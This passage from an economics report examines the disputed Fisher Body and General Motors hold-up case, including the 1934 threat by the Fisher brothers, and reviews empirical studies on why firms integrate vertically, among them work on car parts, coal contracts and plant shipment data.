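Klein replied that the brothers still had a motive to overcharge. They owned about 20 per cent of Fisher Body and, through GM's share scheme for managers, less than 2 per cent of GM. For every extra dollar GM paid, they would have gained about 20 cents as owners of Fisher Body and lost less than two cents as owners of GM. But GM owned 60 per cent of Fisher Body, so by the same arithmetic it would have recovered 60 cents of each extra dollar and lost only 40. GM therefore had less to lose from an overcharge than the price of bodies would suggest.

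Coase also pointed out that GM did not acquire an independent supplier in 1926, since it already held most of the shares. This corrects the many later accounts that omit the 60 per cent stake more than it corrects the 1978 article, which mentions it in a footnote. The point is also less decisive than it looks, because the five-year voting trust kept GM from using its majority until October 1924, and Coase himself says that Fisher Body operated essentially as an independent firm during that time.

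It is less clear whether GM controlled Fisher Body after 1924. Robert Freeland, in a paper published alongside Coase's, argued that GM had effective control once the trust ended. Klein answered that GM still chose only half of Fisher Body's directors. He also cited Lawrence Fisher's testimony that Fisher Body's own managers stayed in charge, and Sloan's statement that GM always had to respect the holders of the other 40 per cent of the shares. If GM had cancelled the contract, those shareholders might have sued.

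### The dispute over Flint

Coase still had to explain why a GM executive had told him in 1932, as he remembered it, that GM bought Fisher Body to make sure body plants were near its assembly plants. He found the explanation in Freeland's paper. In 1925 GM wanted Fisher Body to replace its Detroit plant with a large new one in Flint, Michigan, beside the factory that assembled Buicks. The Fisher brothers wanted to enlarge the Detroit plant and keep shipping bodies the 57 miles to Flint.

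Klein's second account, *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000), centred on this dispute. Klein accepted that Fisher Body had generally built near GM until 1924 and said that the contract had worked well up to then. He now argued that the hold-up took place in 1925 and 1926. By staying in Detroit, Fisher Body avoided paying for a new plant, and it could add 17.6 per cent to the cost of loading and shipping the bodies. GM could not buy elsewhere until 1929, and in 1925 it was so short of bodies that it had to cut its planned production.

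Klein argues that Fisher Body was in effect holding out for a payment, and that GM made that payment when it bought the remaining shares. He calculated that the Fisher brothers received GM stock worth about $65 million for a share of Fisher Body's net assets worth $28.6 million.

Klein also had to explain why Fisher Body would behave well for five years and then stop. He compared a supplier's one-time gain from a hold-up with the future business it would lose. While the loss is larger than the gain, the contract is within what he calls its self-enforcing range, and gaps in its terms do no harm. Klein argued that the surge in GM's demand made Fisher Body's gain larger than its loss.

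Klein saw a difficulty in this, because the same surge also made GM's future business more valuable to Fisher Body. He suggested that closed bodies had become so important that a stoppage would have endangered everything GM had invested, at a time when car makers were competing for a fast-growing market. He offered this only as a possible reason, but thought it clear that the surge had broken the arrangement. *Fisher Body revisited* (Roider, 2006) extends the property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore to include supply contracts, and its model supports the view that the rise in demand was decisive. Such a model shows that Klein's explanation is coherent, but it cannot show that the Fisher brothers acted for that reason.

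Fisher Body also had ordinary reasons to prefer Detroit. It could supply its other important customers there, including Chrysler, more cheaply than from Flint. A plant in Flint would have been useful mainly to GM, and the contract had only about four years left, after which GM could have held up Fisher Body. The brothers also had to consider other shareholders, who owned no part of GM and would have objected to a move made for GM's benefit.

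Klein conceded that Fisher Body could reasonably refuse such an investment without a longer commitment from GM. He objected that Fisher Body used GM's lack of alternatives to bargain for more than a longer contract. But he inferred this from how the dispute ended, and he quoted no letter in which the Fisher brothers asked for such a payment.

Klein's main evidence that Flint was the better site is that GM bought a plant there as soon as it owned Fisher Body outright, and later closed the one in Detroit. This evidence is weaker than it seems because other car makers could no longer buy bodies from Fisher after the merger, so the Detroit plant had lost the customers who made it worth keeping.

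Klein's case is stronger on whether the supply contract was still in force. Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury's history of Pierre du Pont's career said that the two companies renegotiated the cost-plus terms in 1924, and Freeland relied on this. If that was right, Fisher Body could not have been exploiting those terms in 1925. Klein checked the three letters cited in the history and found that the letters concerned only the brothers' employment. In May 1926 Fisher Body's directors told their shareholders that the 1919 contract had a short time left to run, that it had been "exceedingly profitable", and that GM now took about 90 per cent of the company's output. This is strong evidence because it dates from the time and comes from people who knew the contract.

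Coase returned to the case in 2006. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006), a post on the economics blog Organizations and Markets, reports that he found Klein's response to the critics shamefully inadequate. Coase said that the 1978 hold-up charge was discredited and that the Flint disagreement was "a normal business dispute".

### The 1922 renegotiation

By then Klein had a copy of the 1919 contract. Wright (2007), in *Klein v. Coase III*, says that it had previously been unavailable, and that Klein sent it to Coase with a draft of a new paper before Coase published his 2006 article. Wright makes clear that he is not neutral, since Klein had supervised his dissertation and employed him as a research assistant, including on this case. (Klein and colleagues had already cited the Fisher Body board's minutes as the place to find the agreement in 1978, so it is unclear how much of the wording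 they had seen.)

Klein (2007), in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, moves the date of the hold-up back to 1922. Chevrolet's sales were rising, and GM asked Fisher Body to build smaller body plants next to Chevrolet's assembly plants around the country. Klein argues that neither side had foreseen this in 1919. Fisher Body resisted until GM agreed to make half of the additional investment. The 17.6 per cent markup stayed the same. In the earlier example, if GM provides half of the $80 invested for each body, Fisher Body invests only $40 of its own money and earns 44 per cent on it.

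On this account, the refusal to build near GM was only a threat. In his later chapter on hold-up, Klein argues that two parties who know the same facts will agree on the efficient plan, and that the one in the stronger position will take a larger share. Fisher Body could therefore have held up GM even though every plant it built between 1922 and 1924 was next to a GM factory. This fits the evidence Coase had used against the earlier versions, but it makes the claim harder to test, because we would expect to see plants beside GM's with or without a hold-up.

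Klein's 2007 account reverses parts of his 2000 account. In 2000 he took GM's financing of plants as a sign that the contract was working, but in 2007 he described it as the hold-up itself. He had also described the 1926 purchase as GM's payment to Fisher Body. In the later version, GM insisted on and got a price that did not reflect the extra profits since 1922, and the dispute over that price delayed the Flint plant. Klein also now says that GM bought and owned the special tools and dies used to make its bodies, whereas the 1978 account treated stamping equipment as the investment that Fisher Body needed to protect. He now says that investment was the large amount of general capacity that Fisher Body built to serve GM, which it could not have transferred to other customers quickly or without cost.

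None of this makes the last version false, and a scholar who finds the contract should revise his account. But that version depends on GM's payments being, in Klein's words, "contrary to the original understanding". The 1919 contract did not say who would finance new plants, so the payments did not depart from any written term. Coase believed, from what businessmen had told him in 1931–32, that customers normally paid for equipment dedicated to their own use. If that was the custom, GM was paying what a large customer would expect to pay.

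The records of the 1922 discussions also suggest a financial reason. A memorandum that Coase quotes records a meeting that included Pierre du Pont, two other GM executives and Fred Fisher. They agreed that it would be better for Fisher Body not to issue more senior securities, such as bonds, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders. They therefore thought it better for GM to own the assembly plants and lease them to Fisher Body.

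In 2000 Klein described GM's financing of the plants as loans that Fisher Body had to repay. If Fisher Body paid a normal rate of interest, or a rent that covered the cost of the plants, GM transferred no wealth to it. GM transferred wealth only if it provided the plants for less than they cost, or if Fisher Body could pass the rent on to GM in the price of the bodies.

Brooks thinks Fisher Body had good reason to hesitate even if it was not seeking a better deal. Small plants beside Chevrolet's factories would have been badly placed to serve its other customers. While it concentrated on them, rival body makers could have taken its business in Detroit and Cleveland, leaving it in a weaker position when it dealt with GM in 1929. Klein replies that the exclusive contract protected Fisher Body from being held up by GM for seven more years, but that protection would not have made up for customers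 lost in the meantime. Brooks therefore thinks it was reasonable for Fisher Body to want extra money for something the contract did not require.

### Could General Motors have walked away?

All of Benjamin Klein's versions depend on the claim that GM had to buy from Fisher Body until 1929. In 2000 he wrote that GM's only way out was bankruptcy. Victor Goldberg, whose 1976 article brought the term "hold up" into the modern economics of contracts, disputed this in 2008. The economist Peter Klein's blog post *GM-Fisher* (2008) includes the abstracts of Goldberg's paper and Benjamin Klein's reply.

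American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives or promises something in return, which lawyers call consideration. An illusory promise, which leaves the person making it free to do as he likes, doesn't count. Goldberg argued that Fisher Body's promise was illusory, so GM had received nothing in return for its own promise and a court would not have enforced it. Coase's summary of the contract suggests a possible reason. GM was to give Fisher Body as much of its closed-body business as Fisher Body was "able to handle", which seems to commit GM to buy without committing Fisher Body to supply any particular quantity.

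Goldberg thought GM's lawyers must have known this, and he asked what purpose an unenforceable agreement serves. If he is right, GM could have gone to other body makers in 1922 or 1925 without legal penalty, though it would still have needed one with enough capacity. Fisher Body's power over GM would then have come from GM's immediate need for bodies, and the exclusive clause would have added little.

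Benjamin Klein found Goldberg's legal argument unconvincing and also irrelevant, because both companies believed the contract was binding and acted accordingly. There is good evidence that they believed this. Sloan testified that the contract bound GM, and in 1926 Fisher Body's directors told shareholders that GM would be free to buy elsewhere in 1929, which implies that they thought it was not free to do so before then. This evidence supports Klein's explanation of how the two sides bargained. But his theory was that a hold-up can occur because courts will enforce a contract's imperfect terms. If courts would not have enforced these terms, GM was trapped by a mistake about the law, which is not what his theory describes.

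### Facts and inferences

Documents from the period record the plant locations, GM's 60 per cent holding, the contract's continuation into 1926 and the quarrel over Flint, and the main participants in the debate now accept most of these facts. The claim that Fisher Body extracted a better deal in 1922 depends on a few records of negotiations and a fall in its ratio of capital to sales. That ratio would also have fallen if the same plants had simply made more bodies.

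Klein and Coase also disagree about what counts as a hold-up. Klein's definition does not require deceit, so an open demand for more money in 1922 would qualify if GM had no other supplier. Coase compared opportunism to fraud, and he saw nothing like fraud in a supplier's refusal to pay for a customer's new plants. Since no document shows the Fisher brothers deceiving GM, the case for a hold-up depends on accepting both Klein's definition and his account of 1922.

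## Why did General Motors buy the rest of Fisher Body, and what did ownership change?

In 1926, General Motors (GM) bought the last 40 per cent of Fisher Body, paying with GM stock worth about $136 million for shares that the market valued at $92.3 million. Benjamin Klein sees the high price as the payment that ended a hold-up. Other scholars, working from much the same records, think GM had different reasons to buy, such as securing a steady supply of car bodies and the services of the six Fisher brothers.

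### Supply and coordination

Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, argue that GM bought the rest of the company to coordinate production and inventories better, to be sure of enough bodies, and to have the Fisher brothers as executives. They found that the two companies trusted each other before the merger, and they deny that Fisher Body's technology was specific to GM. If they are right, Fisher Body could have used its equipment for other car makers, and the 1978 account starts from a false premise.

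Part of the dispute over technology is about how workers built closed bodies in the 1920s. Klein and colleagues had described these bodies as largely metal, but they were wooden frames with a metal skin. Klein accepts this but replies that they still needed much more specialised investment than the open wooden bodies they replaced. Each metal panel needed its own die, and the industry's spending on such tooling rose from $12 million in 1921 to $36 million in 1928. On Klein's later account, however, GM owned the dies for its own bodies, so Fisher Body's risk came from the location of its plants and its general capacity.

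The historical record, as described in Freeland's *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (2000), supports the supply motive well. In the recession of 1924 the industry's car sales fell by about 12 per cent and GM's by 26 per cent, while Chrysler and Hudson gained ground with closed cars whose bodies came from Fisher Body. GM responded with new models in all its divisions for 1925, and Fisher Body had to make the dies for all of them at once. By February 1925 Chevrolet was losing sales because it was short of bodies, yet that year Fisher Body enlarged a plant to serve Chrysler and hired about 2,000 workers for it.

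Styling also gave GM a reason to bring body design inside the firm. Buyers had begun to choose cars by their looks, and how low a car looked depended on both its body and its chassis. GM's new Pontiac was to share Chevrolet's chassis and parts and differ mainly in its body. GM's managers therefore wanted the final say over both body and chassis engineering.

This explanation and Klein's both depend on gaps in the contract. GM and Fisher Body had planned their production together for years as separate firms, so GM needed ownership only if a contract could not settle designs, deliveries and new capacity well enough in advance. Klein differs from the others in claiming that Fisher Body took advantage of those gaps.

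### The fear that the brothers would leave

Freeland puts more weight on the brothers themselves. GM knew little about making closed bodies in 1919, and William Durant tried to hire the four younger brothers before he offered to buy into the company. (The other two had contracts that kept them from joining a competitor.)

The terms of the 1919 deal show how much GM wanted the Fisher brothers. Besides their salaries and dividends, the brothers got 5 per cent of Fisher Body's profits, which Freeland estimates brought them about $7.5 million by 1924. They also asked for the right to leave if they became unhappy, but GM would not make the deal on that condition.

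The Fisher brothers' profit share and employment contracts both ended on 1 October 1924, five years before the supply contract, so GM could have kept its supplier but lost the brothers who ran it. On the eve of the deadline, both sides feared a "breaking up of relations". At the last moment, they agreed to replace the profit share with a stake in GM's bonus scheme for managers. The brothers had to stay until 1929 to collect in full, and Fisher Body kept more of its earnings for new plants.

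Freeland's evidence explains the 1919 purchase and the 1924 settlement well, but it is less convincing for the 1926 purchase, because the bonus scheme already gave the brothers a reason to stay three more years. He replies that no contract obliged them to. If they had left to start a new business, they would probably have sold their Fisher Body shares or borrowed against them, and a hostile buyer might have ended up with part of GM's most important supplier. GM's managers had Durant in mind. He had lost control of GM, and in October 1925 the trade press reported that he was speculating in its stock to get it back. Freeland says only that fear of a hostile buyer may have played a part.

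The way GM settled the price also supports Freeland's account. Representatives of DuPont, GM's largest shareholder, wanted to sell Fisher Body shares on the open market to push the price down. Alfred Sloan vetoed the plan because it might offend the Fisher brothers and make them leave. GM paid nearly 50% more than the market price, partly because it feared losing the six brothers. Freeland found no sign that they made any threats in 1926, so he does not call this a hold-up. But in both his account and Klein's, the sellers got a better price because GM could not easily do without them.

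Freeland's other main reason for the merger is the cost of new plants. GM planned a large expansion, which the Fisher brothers were reluctant to finance. Roider reports Klein's objection that Fisher Body was finding money for Chrysler's bodies at the same time, and that GM had already lent it money for plants at least three times. GM could have met a shortage of capital with another loan, so the shortage does not explain a merger. The harder problem, which was also behind the Flint dispute, was that the new plant would serve mainly GM.

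### A model of the contract and the merger

Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber asked why the two companies did not write a better contract when demand changed. Roider offers one answer with a model in which either company can pay to improve a plant, and only their total spending matters. The companies can sign a contract for the supply of bodies, but no contract can fix how much they invest. After investing, they bargain. Each gets what it would have received if the talks had failed, plus half of whatever is left.

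Suppose, using invented figures, that each step of improvement to a plant saves Fisher Body 6 on the bodies it makes for GM and makes those bodies worth 3 more to GM. Each step also makes control of the plant worth 2 more to Fisher Body, which could use it to serve other customers, or 3 more to GM. If the two companies agree on how to use the plant together, control is instead worth 8 more to the pair, so each step brings them 6 + 3 + 8 = 17.

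If Fisher Body owns the plant and a contract binds GM to buy from it, the sales would go ahead even if the talks failed. Fisher Body would then gain 6 + 2 = 8 from the step and GM would gain 3. An agreement adds the other 6, which they split equally, so Fisher Body gets 11. If GM owns the plant and there is no supply contract, GM would gain 3 and Fisher Body nothing if the talks failed. An agreement adds the other 14, which they split equally, so GM gets 10.

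In each case only the owner invests, and it invests more when it keeps more of the gain. Fisher Body's 11 is larger than GM's 10, so separate firms with an exclusive contract are the better arrangement, as in 1919.

Then demand for closed cars surges. Suppose each step now makes the bodies worth 5 more to GM, and control of the plant is worth 6 to it. GM's gain as owner rises to 12.5, while Fisher Body's stays at 11.

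| | Gain to the pair from each step | Fisher Body's part, as owner with an exclusive contract | GM's part, as owner with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 17 | 11 | 10 |
| After the surge | 19 | 11 | 12.5 |

After the surge, GM should own the plant and pay for it. In 1926 it did both, buying out Fisher Body and building the Flint plant itself. In general, Fisher Body should be the owner as long as its cost saving plus its value of control exceeds GM's gain from better bodies plus GM's value of control. Fisher Body's total is 8 (6 + 2), while GM's rises from 6 (3 + 3) before the surge to 11 (5 + 6) after it.

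Roider writes that the surge worsened Fisher Body's incentive to invest, but his equations imply that it worsened only in relative terms. Fisher Body's gain from each step of investment stays the same while becoming a smaller part of what the two companies could gain together, and GM's incentive overtakes it. The merger then makes sense even if nobody at Fisher Body behaved badly.

The result depends on two assumptions, that control mattered more to GM than to Fisher Body and that the surge increased GM's gains much more than Fisher Body's. Roider takes both from the history, so the model is not independent evidence about it. The model can explain why GM wanted the plants, but it treats each firm as a single decision-maker and leaves out the skills of the brothers who ran the plants, although Roider accepts that those skills played some part.

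### What General Motors got with the plants

Ownership quickly ended the dispute over plants. GM opened the Flint body plant on 1 November 1926 and began a $40 million expansion across its divisions. Ford, Hudson, Chrysler and others stopped buying from Fisher Body because they expected GM to take all its capacity. Hudson's output was unchanged in 1926, but its profit fell from $21.4 million to $5.4 million, a drop that Freeland attributes largely to the cost of buying body plants and launching new models.

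Freeland thinks GM meant to deprive its rivals of Fisher's bodies. His evidence is Lawrence Fisher's testimony that GM wanted to use Fisher Body's entire capacity. A company short of bodies would have wanted the same thing, so the testimony does not show which motive mattered more.

Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, points out that GM could have owned the plants without buying the company, by buying all the equipment and paying Fisher Body to run it. He also accepts that turning the Fisher brothers from contractors into employees would not by itself have stopped them from making demands.

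On Klein's account, GM gained by buying an organisation. It took over the employment contracts of everyone at Fisher Body, and with them knowledge of what had worked, which no single person held and which stayed in the organisation as employees came and went. Klein compares the organisation to "a big machine called the Fisher Corporation". Once GM owned Fisher Body, it no longer needed a supply contract that fixed the terms on price and left gaps on plant location. It could decide such things as they came up.

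Klein argues that this also protected GM from its new employees. A hold-up would have required many of them to threaten to leave together, which would have been hard to organise, and the brothers could not order the whole workforce to move elsewhere. He accepts that if only a few people had been essential, they could have threatened to leave and take the organisation with them. He thinks it unlikely that the brothers had all the important knowledge themselves, but he offers no evidence from inside the company.

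### The hold-up of 1934

Freeland found evidence that Klein's exception applied. The brothers had received about $68 million for their shares, mostly in GM stock, and borrowed against that stock to invest in the stock market. By 1928, according to one contemporary, they were worth $400 million. The Depression wiped out their fortune and left them with large debts. To pay them, the brothers sold 500,000 GM shares at $24 each in 1931 to DuPont and GM's German subsidiary, Opel.

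By May 1933 share prices were recovering, and the brothers wanted to make their money back. They asked GM or DuPont for an option to buy 200,000 GM shares later at the then-current market price of $40. Both companies refused, though GM gave them a larger part in its bonus scheme. In March 1934 the brothers said they would all leave at once if nothing more was done. They then lowered their demand to 100,000 shares, and Sloan agreed.

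On the other side, William du Pont wrote in a letter that May that most of the executives at the meeting felt the demand was "almost a 'hold up'". DuPont's lawyers then advised that neither company could legally grant the option, so senior officers of both companies granted it from their own shares. The option was worth little unless the shares rose, but each $10 rise above $40 would be worth $1 million to the brothers.

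The threat worked because GM's other managers did not know how to run the body business. According to du Pont's letter, the brothers had deliberately kept Fisher Body apart from the rest of the company. Executives feared the brothers would join a competitor and take many of GM's staff with them. GM also had fewer alternative suppliers, because the large independent makers of closed bodies had almost disappeared since 1926.

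None of the protections theorists had described was enough. GM owned the plants, which by Oliver Hart's account should have made it hard for the brothers to use their skills elsewhere. It had the authority to give them orders, which Williamson's argument relies on, and it employed the whole workforce, which Klein's argument requires.

GM had chosen not to use much of its authority. Sloan left the brothers alone for eight years because he wanted their loyalty and thought that giving orders would provoke resistance. In 1931 he wrote that bringing Fisher Body into GM had needed "much diplomacy". Freeland connects this to Herbert Simon's argument that employees come to identify with their organisation and are then less likely to exploit it. If that explanation is right, the approach worked until the brothers lost their money. It also had a lasting effect, as managers' loyalty to Fisher Body was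 still a major obstacle when GM tried to reorganise in 1983.

The episode fits the definition of hold-up better than anything in the record before the merger. GM had spent heavily on a business it could not run without the brothers, and they used that to get better terms. The evidence is limited because it comes from the people who received the threat. Some of it is in a letter Lammot du Pont wrote in 1943 in response to a shareholders' lawsuit over GM's bonuses, when GM's owners had reason to present the payments as necessary. William du Pont's letter is stronger evidence because he wrote it within weeks of the threat.

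Freeland also concludes that the merger arguably left GM more exposed than before. This is harder to establish, because the brothers had also been close to leaving in 1924, when Fisher Body was still a separate company, and GM had kept them with a stake in its own shares. Nobody knows what they would have demanded in 1934 as the owners of an independent supplier.

GM took steps to stop it happening again. It released the option in three yearly parts, to give the four younger brothers a reason to stay, and made the two eldest retire. It also took over the management of Fisher Body, with the remaining brothers helping. Ownership had given GM the right to put in its own managers, but GM had not used that right for eight years.

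The rival accounts come closest to agreeing that buying the assets did not secure the people. Klein accepts that the brothers' skills stayed with them after the merger, and Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber count access to the brothers' talents among GM's reasons for buying. The letters Freeland cites show the brothers using this to their advantage. The accounts still differ on how much the rest of the workforce knew, and so on how often a few people could do the same in another company.

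### What can one disputed case show?

Coase was at least as troubled by how economists had treated the case as by the case itself. In 2000 he listed textbooks and articles that had repeated the hold-up story, including Williamson's 1985 book. He thought economists relied on theory to predict how people would behave, and so saw no need to find out what people had done. In 2006 he wrote that this led to a "very casual attitude toward checking the facts".

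Brooks gives another example. In 1902 a man named Henry rented rooms in London to watch the coronation procession of Edward VII, but the king fell ill and the procession was postponed. Klein called it a classic hold-up, because the owner would not move the booking to the new date and so violated "the obvious intent of the agreement". The court thought that neither side had considered a cancellation when they made the contract, so the agreement had no obvious intent for the owner to violate.

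Peter Klein replied to Coase on the blog Organizations and Markets. He accepted that the standard story of Fisher Body was wrong in nearly every detail, but thought it had spread innocently, because it was so plausible, memorable and useful for teaching that nobody saw a need to check it. He also argued that the theory does not depend on one case, since dozens or perhaps hundreds of other studies support it. He added that Coase's preference for collecting facts first has a risk too, since Coase himself had complained that an earlier school of economists gathered masses of description with no theory to make sense of it.

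Peter Klein is right that a theory can survive the loss of its favourite example. But if the letters are accurate, the events of 1934 are a counterexample to the claim that ownership removes hold-up. One case cannot show how often fear of hold-up leads firms to merge, especially when economists chose it because it seemed to fit the theory.

Coase's counterexample was A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company he visited in 1932 that made car frames and shipped them hundreds of miles to Michigan. GM was its main customer, and much of its equipment was specific to GM's cars, yet the two companies worked together for decades without merging. In his 1988 article, Klein answered that making frames had larger economies of scale than making bodies, that A. O. Smith supplied several car makers, and that its equipment was apparently less tied to one buyer. These differences may explain why GM bought Fisher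 Body and not A. O. Smith, but two companies are too few to test the explanation.

Brooks therefore thinks the argument over Fisher Body is pointless for the theory of the firm. Coase questioned only how often hold-up leads firms to merge, and no discovery about the Fisher brothers could settle that.

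## How often do firms integrate to avoid hold-up?

Peter Klein told Coase that dozens or perhaps hundreds of other studies supported the theory, regardless of what had happened at Fisher Body. Klein and Howard Shelanski had published a survey of this literature in 1995. A typical study looks at which inputs firms in one industry make and which they buy, and checks whether they tend to make the ones that need more specific investment.

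In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) reviewed about 25 years of research on the subject. They calculate that transactions inside American firms are worth roughly as much as those in markets, so integration is common. They also report "considerable support" for the view that specific investment affects whether a firm makes an input or buys it, and they consider the effect large enough to matter in practice. Firms are also more likely to make an input if it is complex or if business conditions are uncertain, which fits the theory because both leave more gaps in a contract.

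### Car parts, aircraft parts and coal

*Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry* (Monteverde and Teece, 1982) is an early and much-cited test from the car industry, the setting of the Fisher Body story. It focuses more on know-how than on machines. Before a new part goes into production, someone has to develop it and learn how to make it. A supplier that does this work learns things its rivals don't know, and the car maker would have to pay for another supplier to learn them too.

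Suppose two suppliers would each charge $10 for a steering part, and the one that wins the contract spends two years developing it. If catching up would cost the other supplier the equivalent of $2 a part, the winner can charge almost $12 when the contract comes up for renewal. The car maker had a choice of suppliers at the start but lost it by letting one of them do the development.

Monteverde and Teece used a probit model, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes with each case's characteristics. The Acquisition Talk blog post *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022) reprints their conclusion that General Motors (GM) and Ford were more likely to design and make a component themselves if relying on a supplier for development would have given that supplier an advantage it could exploit. When a car maker does the work itself, its employees acquire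 the know-how. They can still leave with it, as the Fisher brothers threatened to do in 1934, but no outside supplier can use it to raise the price.

Scott Masten found a similar pattern in a 1984 study of an aerospace contractor, which tended to make parts itself when they were both complex and specialised to its product.

Long-term contracts are the other protection that Klein and colleagues described in 1978, and the coal industry provides evidence on their use. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. Where relationship-specific investments mattered more, the parties committed themselves for longer when they signed and relied less on repeated bargaining.

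*The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin* (Kerkvliet and Shogren, 2001) examines 89 contracts signed between 1972 and 1984 in one Wyoming coal region. Contracts ran longer where the mine had invested more in its reserves and where the utility had invested more in generating units built for a particular coal. Partners who had dealt with each other before signed shorter contracts, perhaps because they trusted each other more and needed less written protection.

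Kosnik and Lange (2009) report that the average length of coal contracts fell from around 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 years in the 1990s. Over this period, changes in regulation gave mines and power plants more trading partners to choose from, and a buyer with alternatives is less vulnerable to hold-up by any one seller. Spot markets, where buyers pay the current price for immediate delivery, still accounted for only about 15 per cent of sales.

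The coal studies show that specific investment can change how firms trade without leading them to merge. Many utilities with a great deal at stake signed a long contract instead of owning the mine. How much firms fear hold-up is therefore a poor guide to how many mergers that fear causes.

### What the correlations leave open

Researchers can rarely measure directly how much a firm stands to lose. In the printing-press example, the $2,000 a day at risk depends on what the second publisher would have paid, and nobody needs to make or record that offer while the first contract lasts. So they use rough substitutes, such as the development work a part needs or a mine's investment in its reserves.

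These substitutes may also reflect other reasons to integrate. A car maker might itself make a part that needs a lot of development because its own engineers are better at the work, or because it doesn't want a supplier to show the design to a rival. Either reason would apply even if no supplier could hold the car maker up.

Firms also choose their investments together with their ownership. Klein and colleagues pointed out in 1978 that an owner who fears being locked in will buy general-purpose equipment. If he merges with his customer, he can safely buy specialised equipment. A study would then find specialised equipment inside integrated firms and general-purpose equipment outside them, but the specialised equipment would be a result of integration rather than its cause.

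Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, tried to avoid this problem by studying a change in the law that the firms had not chosen. The Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990 affected how American utilities bought coal, and Kacker used a feature of its design to run a difference-in-difference test, which compares how behaviour changed among those the law affected with how it changed among the others over the same period. The results broadly supported the theory's predictions about what happens when investments become less specific. This is better evidence of cause than a simple correlation, but it concerns the terms of coal contracts and provides little evidence about ownership.

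Power plants may also sign long coal contracts to avoid price risk. *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants*, an article on the trade site Mining.com, reports a study by the economist Jha of coal purchases by virtually every American power plant from 1983 to 1997. Plants that faced more uncertainty about the spot price signed longer contracts. Jha argues that these plants, whose own prices were regulated, wanted steady costs as well as low ones. A utility might therefore want a long contract even if dozens of mines were competing to supply it. The effect that Joskow found may be partly due to this wish for steady prices.

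Even a reliable result may not show which theory of integration is right, because the usual measures of specificity do not record which side's investment has become more valuable. Lafontaine and Slade, drawing on the economist Michael Whinston, give the example of a supplier whose investment becomes more valuable to the relationship. The quasi-rent rises, so transaction-cost theory predicts that the customer is more likely to buy the supplier. Property-rights theory predicts the opposite, because the supplier would invest less if it no longer owned its assets.

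High specificity may even favour separate firms. The theoretical paper *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration* reaches this result where outside options matter and people can invest in several ways. For example, a separate supplier with good prospects elsewhere may spend money on pleasing other customers simply to bargain harder with its main one. A supplier whose equipment is worth almost nothing to anyone else has no reason to do this, so its main customer has less reason to take it over.

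Lafontaine and Slade accept that researchers have not always handled the statistical problems satisfactorily, but they think the evidence as a whole is often strong enough to overcome much of their scepticism. That is reasonable if the problems differ from one study to another, since separate errors are unlikely to all point the same way. But if firms generally choose their investments and ownership together, most of the studies share the same bias, and adding more studies doesn't remove it. Very few studies test whether firms that integrated in line with the theory did better than the others.

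### Plants that supply almost nothing to their owners

Make-or-buy studies usually examine who makes a given input. In *Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?*, a 2012 working paper whose final version appeared in 2014, Atalay, Hortacsu and Syverson instead traced where the products of firm-owned plants went. If a firm owns a supplier to secure its inputs, it should receive a good share of that supplier's output.

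They used US Census Bureau records of who owned each plant and a government survey of individual shipments in 1993 and 1997. They treated two industries as vertically linked if at least 1 per cent of one industry's sales went to the other. Their sample was limited to plants whose owners also had a plant in the linked industry further down the chain. It contained about 67,500 observations, each covering one plant in one year, and 6.3 million shipments. They counted a shipment as internal if it went to a postal district where the same firm owned a plant that could use the product.

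Almost half of the upstream plants reported no internal shipments. At the median plant, internal shipments were 0.4 per cent of shipments by number and less than 0.1 per cent by value. Even a plant at the 90th percentile sent more than 60 per cent of its output to other firms.

Atalay and colleagues tried several ways to increase these shares. When they counted as internal every shipment to the same postal district as any of the firm's plants, whatever that plant did, the median rose only to 4.9 per cent. When they counted every shipment to a county where the firm had a downstream plant, it rose to 7.2 per cent, and a quarter of the plants still had no internal shipments.

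A more serious objection is that a large upstream plant could meet all its owner's needs with a small part of its output. They give the example of a company whose mill makes $100 million of copper billets and whose pipe plant needs only $10 million of them. If the mill supplies them all, only 10 per cent of its shipments are internal, yet the pipe plant gets everything it needs from its own firm. So for some of the firms they divided internal shipments by the smaller of what the firm made upstream and what it used downstream. The copper company would then score 100 per cent. The median for the actual firms was 0.3 per cent, and 44.4 per cent of them had no internal shipments. When they matched the products more exactly, the share with none rose to 65.3 per cent. Many firms bought from outsiders the same sort of product that they made themselves.

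They also looked at plants whose purchase gave a firm its first vertical link, since firms should be most likely to buy a supplier for its goods in these deals. The sample had only about 300 observations, but 68 per cent of them showed no internal shipments.

Atalay and colleagues infer that most firms own linked plants to share things other than goods, such as management, marketing know-how and research results. They found that acquired plants began shipping to places their new owners already served and making products their new owners already made. Plants in vertically linked firms were also larger and more productive than others in their industries, mostly because they already were before they joined. Plants in similarly large firms were much alike whether or not the firm was vertically linked. On this account, a company that owns both a mill and a pipe factory is often a large, well-run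 company that has expanded into a neighbouring business.

This evidence weakens the claim that fear of hold-up explains most vertical ownership, but it is compatible with the make-or-buy results. A car maker may well be more likely to make a highly specialised part itself, even if most vertical ownership in the economy has other causes. A small group of plants also behaves as the theory predicts. About 1.2 per cent shipped only to their own firm. These plants were large, which is partly why internal shipments made up 16 per cent of the total value, far above the share for the median plant.

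A firm can also gain bargaining power from a plant it hardly uses. In the equipment example earlier in this report, the investor's right to run the machine without the supplier's people improved its terms, even though it never did so. A company that could turn to its own mill in a dispute might get a better price from outside mills. The shipment records cannot rule this out, but it seems a poor explanation for thousands of plants, many of which would have to change what they make or whom they serve before their owners could use them this way.

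Shops and restaurants provide other evidence that ownership often has little to do with supply. According to Lafontaine and Slade, companies with a brand franchise more of their outlets where the franchisee's effort matters more, and own more of them where the value of the brand matters more. They also own relatively more of their large outlets. These patterns fit a theory about how to motivate managers. But the theory also predicts that firms will own the riskier outlets to shield local managers from losses, and in practice firms tend to franchise them.

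### Customer-owned tools and A. O. Smith

The businessmen Coase consulted in 1932 told him that a customer could own the special equipment in its supplier's plant. In a letter that May he also mentioned "a number of other contractual devices", but did not record what they were.

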